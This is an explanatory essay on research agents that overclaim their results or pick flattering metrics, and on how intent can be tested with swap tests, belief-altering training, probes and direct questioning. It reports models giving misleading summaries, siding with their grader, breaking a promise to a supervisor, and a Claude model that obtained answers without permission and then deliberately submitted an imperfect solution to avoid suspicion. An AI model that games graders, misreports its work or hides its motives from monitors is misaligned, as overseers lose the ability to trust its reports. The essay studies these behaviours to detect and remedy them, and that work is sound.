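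This is one researcher's experience with two models, on tasks he chose because they were hard. He says that he is guessing about the causes and that typical programming work would show the problem less. He gave a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be much rarer on tasks equally hard relative to the models' abilities. Evidence since then is mixed. If Digital Applied's figures are right, Claude Fable 5 is far more honest in its coding summaries than an older model, but it still often misled its user in OverclaimBench.

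Some readers thought Greenblatt was too generous. They argued that if a model does whatever training would have rewarded, it may simply be trying to produce convincing work, and half-conscious drives aren't needed to explain its behavior. A commenter on the Redwood Research post raised the opposite doubt, asking how anyone can distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it.

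### Other explanations

Weak ability is a poor explanation of Greenblatt's examples, because the models gave the right answer as soon as he asked a direct question. Weak ability would produce false reports, since an agent that can't see that its baseline is broken will describe the comparison as sound. But it should also lead agents to undersell good work about as often as they oversell bad work, and Greenblatt almost never saw a model express doubt about the quality of its work.

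Lost context is another possible explanation. An agent's context window is limited, so on a long task it may work from a summary that omits the failures, as Trehan and Chopra's agents did. Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it ran out of context. But Opus 4.6 has a context window of a million tokens, and Greenblatt found that its problems tended to start at around 500,000 to 700,000. When the model could answer correctly if asked, it clearly still had the information. Lost context may explain why an agent rushed the ending, but an agent that still had the facts could have reported that it rushed.

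Models may also overclaim because they imitate people who do. The human text they learn from includes many papers that report successes and few that report failures. If imitation were the whole explanation, a model would overclaim as much before reinforcement learning as after it. Wen and colleagues first trained question-answering models to imitate human arguments, and at that stage people accepted 41% to 47% of the models' wrong answers. After reinforcement learning, people accepted 65% to 70%. In that experiment, imitation gave the models some ability to mislead, and reinforcement learning increased it.

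The hardest alternative to rule out is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. If every training task has a solution and the grader never makes a mistake, a model could learn either to do the work and report it truthfully or to deliver a success, and both goals would earn full marks. On a later task where the honest answer is that the method doesn't work, a model with the second goal will look for a success to report, even though no grader ever rewarded a false claim.

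This calls for a different fix than the five-step argument does. Developers need better graders if their graders are rewarding false reports, but if the training tasks were too uniform, even a perfect grader wouldn't help, and developers need to add tasks where the correct report is a failure or a null result. Greenblatt is unsure how much of the problem would remain if developers perfected the incentives on their existing tasks.

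### From false claims to flattering tests

None of these experiments trained a model by rewarding it for reporting on tests it had designed itself. The claim that models that learn to overclaim also learn to select favourable conditions is therefore an inference.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning on success signals trains agents to overclaim. The models that Wen and colleagues trained learned to pick out supportive evidence from a passage and ignore the rest, which is a kind of favourable selection, though of quotations rather than datasets. Greenblatt's observations are closer to the selection of evaluation conditions. He reports, with less confidence than his other observations, that models avoid testing a finished program from end to end and prefer narrow tests that they can be fairly sure of passing. He guesses that failed tests went with low rewards in training, so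 the models learned to avoid seeing failures.

But narrow tests are also quicker to write, and Greenblatt adds that the models may just have poor judgment about testing. There is also evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning trains agents to overclaim. Agent Laboratory kept to an unflattering metric in 10 runs, and one group of Arcadia Impact's agents replaced an easy test with harder ones of their own.

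Selecting favourable tests may also be harder to learn than overclaiming. An agent can oversell any result by changing a sentence at the end, but to select a favourable test it has to guess in advance which one will make its method look good, or run several and leave some out. If the grader's reward arrives days later, training may not attribute it to the choice of dataset.

A developer could test the inference by training two copies of an agent on the same research tasks. One copy's grader would see only the report, while the other's would see every result. The developer would then give both copies new, ungraded tasks and control which dataset looks best. If only the first copy chose whichever dataset looked best, being graded on the report alone would be the likely cause.

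### Paying for different reports

Developers can reward an agent for admitting failure. For gpt-5-thinking, the successor to o3, OpenAI built tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded the model for saying so. Some programming tasks needed a network connection that wasn't there. In other tasks, a browsing tool returned only errors, or a question referred to an image that OpenAI had removed. The table gives the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive.

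| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

These are large improvements, but the tests closely resemble the training tasks, and the two models differ in many other ways. In a sample of conversations representative of real use, a monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. That is a drop of a little more than half, compared with a drop of nearly 90% in the test with the missing images. OpenAI was still testing for deceptive behaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking, and by then its tests covered two more kinds, which it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

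An admission of failure can itself become the bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model on school maths with 1 point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model was right 70.1% of the time, so giving up becomes the better bet once the penalty exceeds

0.701 / (1 − 0.701) ≈ 2.3 points

The model kept answering when the penalty was roughly 3 but almost stopped when it was about 9, even though it could solve most of the problems. A developer who punishes research agents too harshly for false claims might similarly end up with agents that call every result inconclusive.

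Another remedy is to give the grader access to the agent's trace. In the classifier example, a short program could count the conditions in the agent's logs and compare the total with the number in the report. The selective report would then lose its advantage, and the reward for the honest one would not change.

A grader that reads the whole trace has to be harder to persuade than most AI reviewers are now. Greenblatt found that agents' write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that a failed project had succeeded, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. Reviewers did better when he named the kind of cheating, and when he told them not to trust existing descriptions. A grader should therefore examine the raw results before it reads the agent's description of them. The developer must also prevent the agent from editing its own logs, or training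 may teach it to discard error messages, as in the example by Lang and colleagues.

Developers could also reward confession separately. After the agent submits its report, they would ask it to list every shortcut, failed run and omitted result. The grader would mark this list only for accuracy and completeness, and nothing in it would lower the report's mark. Since the models that Greenblatt used usually told the truth when he asked them directly, the approach seems promising for gaps that an agent knows about. It would help less when an agent wrongly believes that its summary is complete.

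The grader still needs the trace to tell whether a confession is complete. Without it, a short list of minor faults could earn as much reward as an honest confession. And if the report earns the same reward as before, the agent has no reason to stop overselling its results there. The company would learn about the nine losses only if somebody passed on the confession with the report.

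## Telling intent apart from behaviour

An agent that discloses every result it omitted hasn't explained why it omitted them, and it may not know why. The company that receives a report covering only customer messages can't tell either, since the same report could result from an instruction, a preference for favourable results or a faulty script.

### What "intent" can mean

In its most demanding sense, intent requires the agent to be aware that it was trying to make the new method look good. There is no accepted test of whether a language model is aware of anything, so a company can't use this sense of intent to settle a complaint about a report.

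A less demanding sense of intent requires that the model's internal activity encode a goal, such as getting a high mark, and that this goal steer what the model does. Researchers with access to the model's internals can look for both.

Motivated selection is intentional in the least demanding sense of intent, which concerns only an agent's choices. In this sense, an agent acts for the sake of an outcome if it would choose differently once its choice no longer brought that outcome about.

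Requiring awareness of the motive would be strange even for people. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) argues that people who want to reach a particular conclusion search their memory for beliefs and rules that support it. A student who hopes to do well may recall more of her successes than her failures. People draw the conclusion they want only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and strong evidence can force them to give it up. But they don't realise that their goal influenced the search, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had had a different goal.

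Nobody has shown that language models reason in the same way. Still, an agent may have had a motive for choosing customer messages even if its explanation is sincere and sensible, because a motivated search might have produced that explanation.

### Would the agent act differently?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a precise definition of intent in the sense that concerns only choices. An agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under a different action would make that action just as good for the agent.

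In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, Bob would not burn the garage, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

Write U for how good things turn out for the agent, π for what it does and π̂ for something else it could have done. The agent intended a set of outcomes Y if, for some alternative π̂,

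E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the inequality. (The full definition fixes the outcomes only in the circumstances where the agent's action makes a difference, so lucky outcomes that would have happened anyway don't count.)

Suppose an agent cares only about its mark. It would get 0.7 for a report on customer messages, where the new method wins, and 0.2 for one on court judgments, where the method loses, so it chooses customer messages. If the report on court judgments were also guaranteed to show a win, it would earn 0.7 too. The agent would then have no reason to prefer customer messages, so it intended to show a win. The report on customer messages is also shorter, because the texts it quotes are short. But the report on court judgments would still earn only 0.2 if it were just as short, so the agent did not intend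 to be brief.

An agent can have several reasons for the same choice. Ward and colleagues describe a woman who gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, but who wouldn't give for only one of these benefits. An agent might likewise choose accuracy both because the new method wins on it and because it is the most familiar metric, so finding an innocent reason in the trace doesn't rule out a motivated one.

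Under this definition, "the agent meant to mislead us" is a stronger accusation than "the agent wanted a good mark". If the mark depends on a reader believing that the new method is generally better, that false belief is a means to the mark, so the agent intended it. But if a program awards the mark by counting wins, the company's false belief is a side effect, like Alice's car. Some legal definitions of intent also include side effects that are almost certain to follow.

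An outsider can't observe an agent's U directly. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second definition, based on behaviour, in which the observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that always acts optimally for its goals and picks π over π̂ only when π is strictly better.

They tried this on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that it gave its first answer in order to get the user to call for help.

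The definition gave the wrong answer in another case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues think the extra sentence may have alerted GPT-4 to what it was translating, or changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. It is hard to change one fact in a prompt without changing something else.

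### The swap test

To test whether a research agent is choosing datasets so that its report shows the new method winning, an experimenter could alter the results so that the method wins on a different dataset. A motivated agent would then have to change its choice to keep the win. Making the method win on every dataset is less informative, because a motivated agent would have no reason to prefer any of them and might stick with customer messages out of habit.

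Suppose the company hasn't said whether rare topics matter, so accuracy and the balanced score are equally defensible. The experimenter prepares a folder of results in which the new method leads by two points on accuracy and trails by two on the balanced score, then asks the agent for a report with one headline metric. A second folder is identical, except that the new method leads on the balanced score and trails on accuracy. The experimenter runs the agent many times on each folder, each time in a fresh session, and randomises which metric comes first in the files.

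If the agent picks whichever metric shows the lead, instead of always picking accuracy or following the order of the files, it is selecting on results. The lead on one metric should be the same size as the deficit on the other, because otherwise an agent might reasonably pick the metric that shows the larger difference. Luo and colleagues ran a similar experiment with two metrics, but Agent Laboratory chose its metric before it had any scores in half of its runs.

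One favourable choice is weak evidence. Suppose a motivated agent picks the favourable metric 80% of the time and an arbitrary one picks it 50% of the time. A single favourable pick is then 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 times as probable if the agent is motivated. For k favourable picks in 10 runs, the ratio is

(0.8 / 0.5)^k × (0.2 / 0.5)^(10 − k)

| Favourable picks in 10 runs | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | About 9 to 1 against a motive |
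| 7 | 1.7 to 1 for a motive |
| 8 | 6.9 to 1 for a motive |
| 9 | About 27 to 1 for a motive |
| 10 | About 110 to 1 for a motive |

If the company initially assumed that one agent in ten is motivated, a single favourable pick would raise the probability that the agent that made it is motivated to 15%, and nine favourable picks out of ten would raise it to 75%.

The 50% figure holds only because the experimenter swaps the scores. If the new method always happened to win on accuracy, an agent with a harmless habit of reporting accuracy would pick the favourable metric every time. A company therefore can't run this calculation on old reports.

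Weak motives are also much harder to detect. An agent that picks the favourable metric 80% of the time would take about 17 runs on average to produce evidence of 27 to 1. At 60%, it would take about 165 runs, if the experimenter tested for that rate.

Unlike a person, an agent can face the same decision again with no memory of the first time. An investigator can copy its session from just before the choice, swap the scores, let the copy continue, and repeat this as often as needed. These runs give evidence about this agent in this project, which a single trace often can't. The investigator must also change every earlier mention of the scores, including the agent's own remarks, or the copy may notice the contradiction and suspect a test.

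Even a clear result can have several explanations. The agent may be trying to please the company or a grader, or the software around the language model may be making the choice. Or, like the people Kunda describes, the agent may sincerely come to think that accuracy is the right metric whenever the new method wins on it.

### Checking unwelcome results harder

An agent can favour the new method without choosing among metrics. It might accept each win immediately but respond to each loss by rerunning the test, inspecting the code and adding seeds. Each of these checks would look like good practice to someone reading the trace.

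Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes how the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested people for this kind of bias. They told people that the test was for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see if it turned green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour, so the same result was good news for one group and bad news for the other. People waited longer before accepting the result when it was bad news.

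This is a swap test, but wishes may not fully explain the result. Most people expect to be healthy, so the bad news was also surprising. According to Edwards and Smith (1996), it is widely accepted that people scrutinise arguments more closely when the arguments conflict with their existing beliefs. Kunda recounts a long dispute over whether wishes or prior beliefs explain such findings. In the 1970s, critics showed that prior beliefs could explain every study that claimed to show motivated reasoning, and some theorists concluded that the question might be impossible to settle.

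Checking surprising results harder can be perfectly rational. Suppose 5% of an agent's scripts contain a bug that reverses the result, and the agent has good reason to be 90% sure that the new method is better on customer messages. If the script reports a loss, the chance that a bug caused it is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

After a win, the chance of a bug is only about 0.6%. An agent that cared only about accuracy would look for a bug after a loss but might not after a win. If it had no idea which method was better, the chance of a bug would be 5% after either result, so it would have no such reason to check one more closely.

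An experimenter should therefore vary what the agent expects separately from what its principal hopes for. In one version of the task, the company might say it has invested heavily in the new method and hopes it wins. In another, it might say that switching would be expensive and that it hopes the present classifier wins. The earlier evidence would be evenly balanced in both versions. If the agent uses more runs to check the new method's losses in the first version and its wins in the second, it is probably checking whichever results the company doesn't want.

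Unequal checking distorts the results whatever its cause. If the agent finds every bug that makes the new method lose and none that makes it win, all the remaining errors favour the new method. The simplest remedy is to require the same checks after either result.

### Changing what a model thinks its grader wants

Swapping scores can show that an agent prefers favourable results, but not whom it is trying to satisfy. One way to find out is to change what it believes about its grader. Describing the grader in the prompt may not work, because models sometimes recognise a test and do what they think the tester wants.

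*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead changes a model's beliefs through further training. The paper measures reward-seeking, which it defines as how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to spot in ordinary use because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developer as long as the grader and developer agree.

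The team generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that presented invented facts as true. In one set, OpenAI's automatic code grader gave higher scores to Python code with list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list), while users preferred ordinary loops. The other set reversed the two preferences. The team trained one copy of a model on each set, gave both the same programming tasks and counted how often each used comprehensions.

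The second party is there because a well-meaning model might assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. When the documents put the two in conflict, that assumption no longer works. If R is the share of programs with the feature, then

gap = R(grader wants it, users don't) − R(users want it, grader doesn't)

and a positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The team tested three features of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented EU laws. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in favour of the grader over each of the other parties grew during training. Gaps between the other parties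 changed comparatively little. The growth in the grader's favour was clear in some tests and uncertain in others.

The team then used the same method to study honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership demanded finishing the task at all costs. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

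| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did in the 87% condition, so the documents didn't turn an honest model into a dishonest one. The model mostly stopped breaking its promise when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. Believing that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty had no comparable effect. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

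To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They also examined a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained with rewards it could earn by tampering with tests. On short Python tasks, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, against 33 for the original. The gap for Kimi K2.5, a different model, rose from 2 points to 15 after similar training.

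All the o3 results come from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. The team had to adjust the documents and training extensively before the method worked, so if the method found no gap in a new model, that model might not have learned what the documents said. The extra training might also change a model in ways unrelated to the grader.

None of these experiments involved choosing datasets or metrics. A developer could extend the method by writing one set of documents in which graders of research reward large headline gains and principals want complete tables, and another in which graders reward complete tables and principals want large headline gains. If the agent's choice of headline followed the grader, that would be much better evidence about motivated selection than coding style is. A company that only pays to use a model usually couldn't run this test, because it can't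 retrain the model this way.

### What agents write and what they encode

Most current models write out some reasoning before they act, and an investigator can look there for a motive. Occasionally a model comes close to admitting a bad one. Højmark and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic that is hard to explain innocently. A Claude model got hold of the correct answers without permission, then handed in a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

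The absence of such a remark is much weaker evidence. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two of the o3 checkpoints wrote about their grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, a model acted to satisfy its grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues add that even when a model writes about its grader, the reasoning often doesn't lead clearly to what it does next. Penalising incriminating remarks in training may also produce models that leave out the remarks but keep the behaviour.

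Researchers can also look for a motive in a model's internal activity. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned one. But a model can encode a fact without using it. Bottman and Oblomkov's probe could still identify which puzzles had a valid proof after their models had stopped answering honestly, so it showed what information the models had, but not what they were aiming at.

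Changing the internal activity gives better evidence. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's representation of the grader during training tasks, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. The representation evidently affected what the model did, which comes close to showing that the model represented a goal. But this doesn't show why the model chose a particular metric in a particular report, and few people outside the developer can run such an experiment.

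### Asking the agent

An investigator can also ask an agent about its intent. Arcadia Impact's team copied a worker's session partway through a run and questioned the copy about its goal, which left the original undisturbed. Another model then rated the worker from 0 (pursuing only the measurement) to 100 (pursuing what the researchers wanted). Drops in this score led the team to the worker that was submitting near-duplicates, among others. The team acknowledges that a worker could lie, but found the questions surprisingly useful.

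A reader of the team's account objected that an answer to a direct question is the weakest kind of evidence, since it partly reflects what the agent predicts the questioner expects. The team asked, for example, whether the worker would behave differently without competition, which hints that something might be wrong. The team also had several hundred submissions recording what the workers did, and the reader suggested looking for places where the answers conflict with them.

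The objection is right that an agent's answer is weak evidence on its own. A sincere agent might also be wrong about its own reasons, as people are in Kunda's account. But the team mainly used the answers to decide where to look. It could check an admission of near-duplicate submissions against the submissions themselves, though a denial would have been far less useful.

Behaviour can be puzzling too. Another reader described an agent, running on Claude Fable, that had to write a program to redraw images out of polygons. It could submit programs and see their scores on a hidden set of images. It was told that this set was only a stand-in, and that the real goal was to do well on a second set whose scores it would never see. Yet its last 13 submissions were the same algorithm with different random seeds, as it looked for a lower error on the first set. This barely helped with the real goal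 and used up most of its attempts.

The agent may have learned to maximise any score it can see, or it may have mistaken lucky seeds for real improvements. It may also have run out of ideas and used new seeds to fill a quota, since the instructions required 20 submissions before it could finish. The developer could use Ward and colleagues' approach to separate these explanations. If the agent stopped trying seeds when the quota was removed, the quota was probably the reason. If it continued without a quota but stopped when the scores were hidden, it was probably trying to raise its score, though it might still have believed that a lucky seed was a real improvement.

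### Does the motive matter?

One view is that an agent's report should be judged without regard to motive. A company that replaces a good classifier with a worse one loses the same amount whether the agent whose report misled it was scheming or careless. Smyth and colleagues defined overclaiming without reference to intent so that they could compare what an agent reported with what its tool calls showed. People who disagree about whether a language model can intend anything can still agree that it never opened a file. If a company had to prove a motive before it could call a report misleading, an agent that wrote nothing incriminating would always have a defence.

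Some safety measures also work when a system's intent is unknown. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that AI control (restricting and monitoring AI systems that may be untrustworthy) assumes the worst about a system's motives by default. It therefore also works against systems with milder motives, but it does little about sloppy work.

The same essay gives a good reason to look for the causes of behaviour. It argues that AI systems that aim to do well in training and evaluation will put effort only into what somebody might check, so their research could look excellent but be worthless. Similar work could also come from an AI that never learned to do hard-to-check tasks well, because its training gave it little feedback on them, or from one that isn't trying very hard.

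These causes call for different remedies. Redwood Research expects an AI that is pursuing rewards to change quickly when its developer rewards something better. If the AI trusts its prompt's description of the reward, accurately describing the new reward might be enough. An AI that lacks the skill would need more training, regardless of its prompt. The remedy can therefore also serve as a rough test. If the developer announces that somebody will rerun every row of the table, and the agent's reports immediately become complete, the agent was already able to write complete reports.

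The company should probably make the announcement before the work starts. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgments were less biased, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. Agents may be different, but announcing early takes no extra work.

Knowing an agent's motive is less useful if the motive changes. Redwood Research warns that an AI's motivations at the start of a deployment may differ from those it has later. Arcadia Impact's workers, for example, went back to chasing scores after losing first place. A swap test in a low-pressure session may not predict what the same agent will do on a leaderboard, so the experimenter should reproduce the pressures of the real job as closely as possible.

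Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear what the company has to decide.

| Judgement | Does it depend on intent? | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A statement in the report is false | No | The trace |
| An omission misleads the reader | No | The trace, and what the reader has to decide |
| The test was too weak for the claim | No | The design, the data and the number of tries |
| The agent narrowed the test because of the results | Partly: the reason matters, awareness doesn't | A dated plan or a swap test |
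| The agent gamed its instructions | Partly: it depends on whether the agent could tell what they were for | The prompt and the files it read |
| The agent lied | Yes | What it knew, and whether it aimed to deceive |
| The agent selected results from a motive | Yes, but not a conscious one | Repeated swap tests |
| The agent will do it again on another task | Often | Swap tests under realistic pressure |

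The company needs to know the cause only if the possible causes call for different remedies. It could start by having a separate program print all 12 rows in every report, which would expose the nine losses whether the agent had preferred the wins or a script had dropped the other rows. If the agent then began to leave out long texts before running anything, the company would have to find out whether the agent was saving money or avoiding losses, and a swap test would be worth running.
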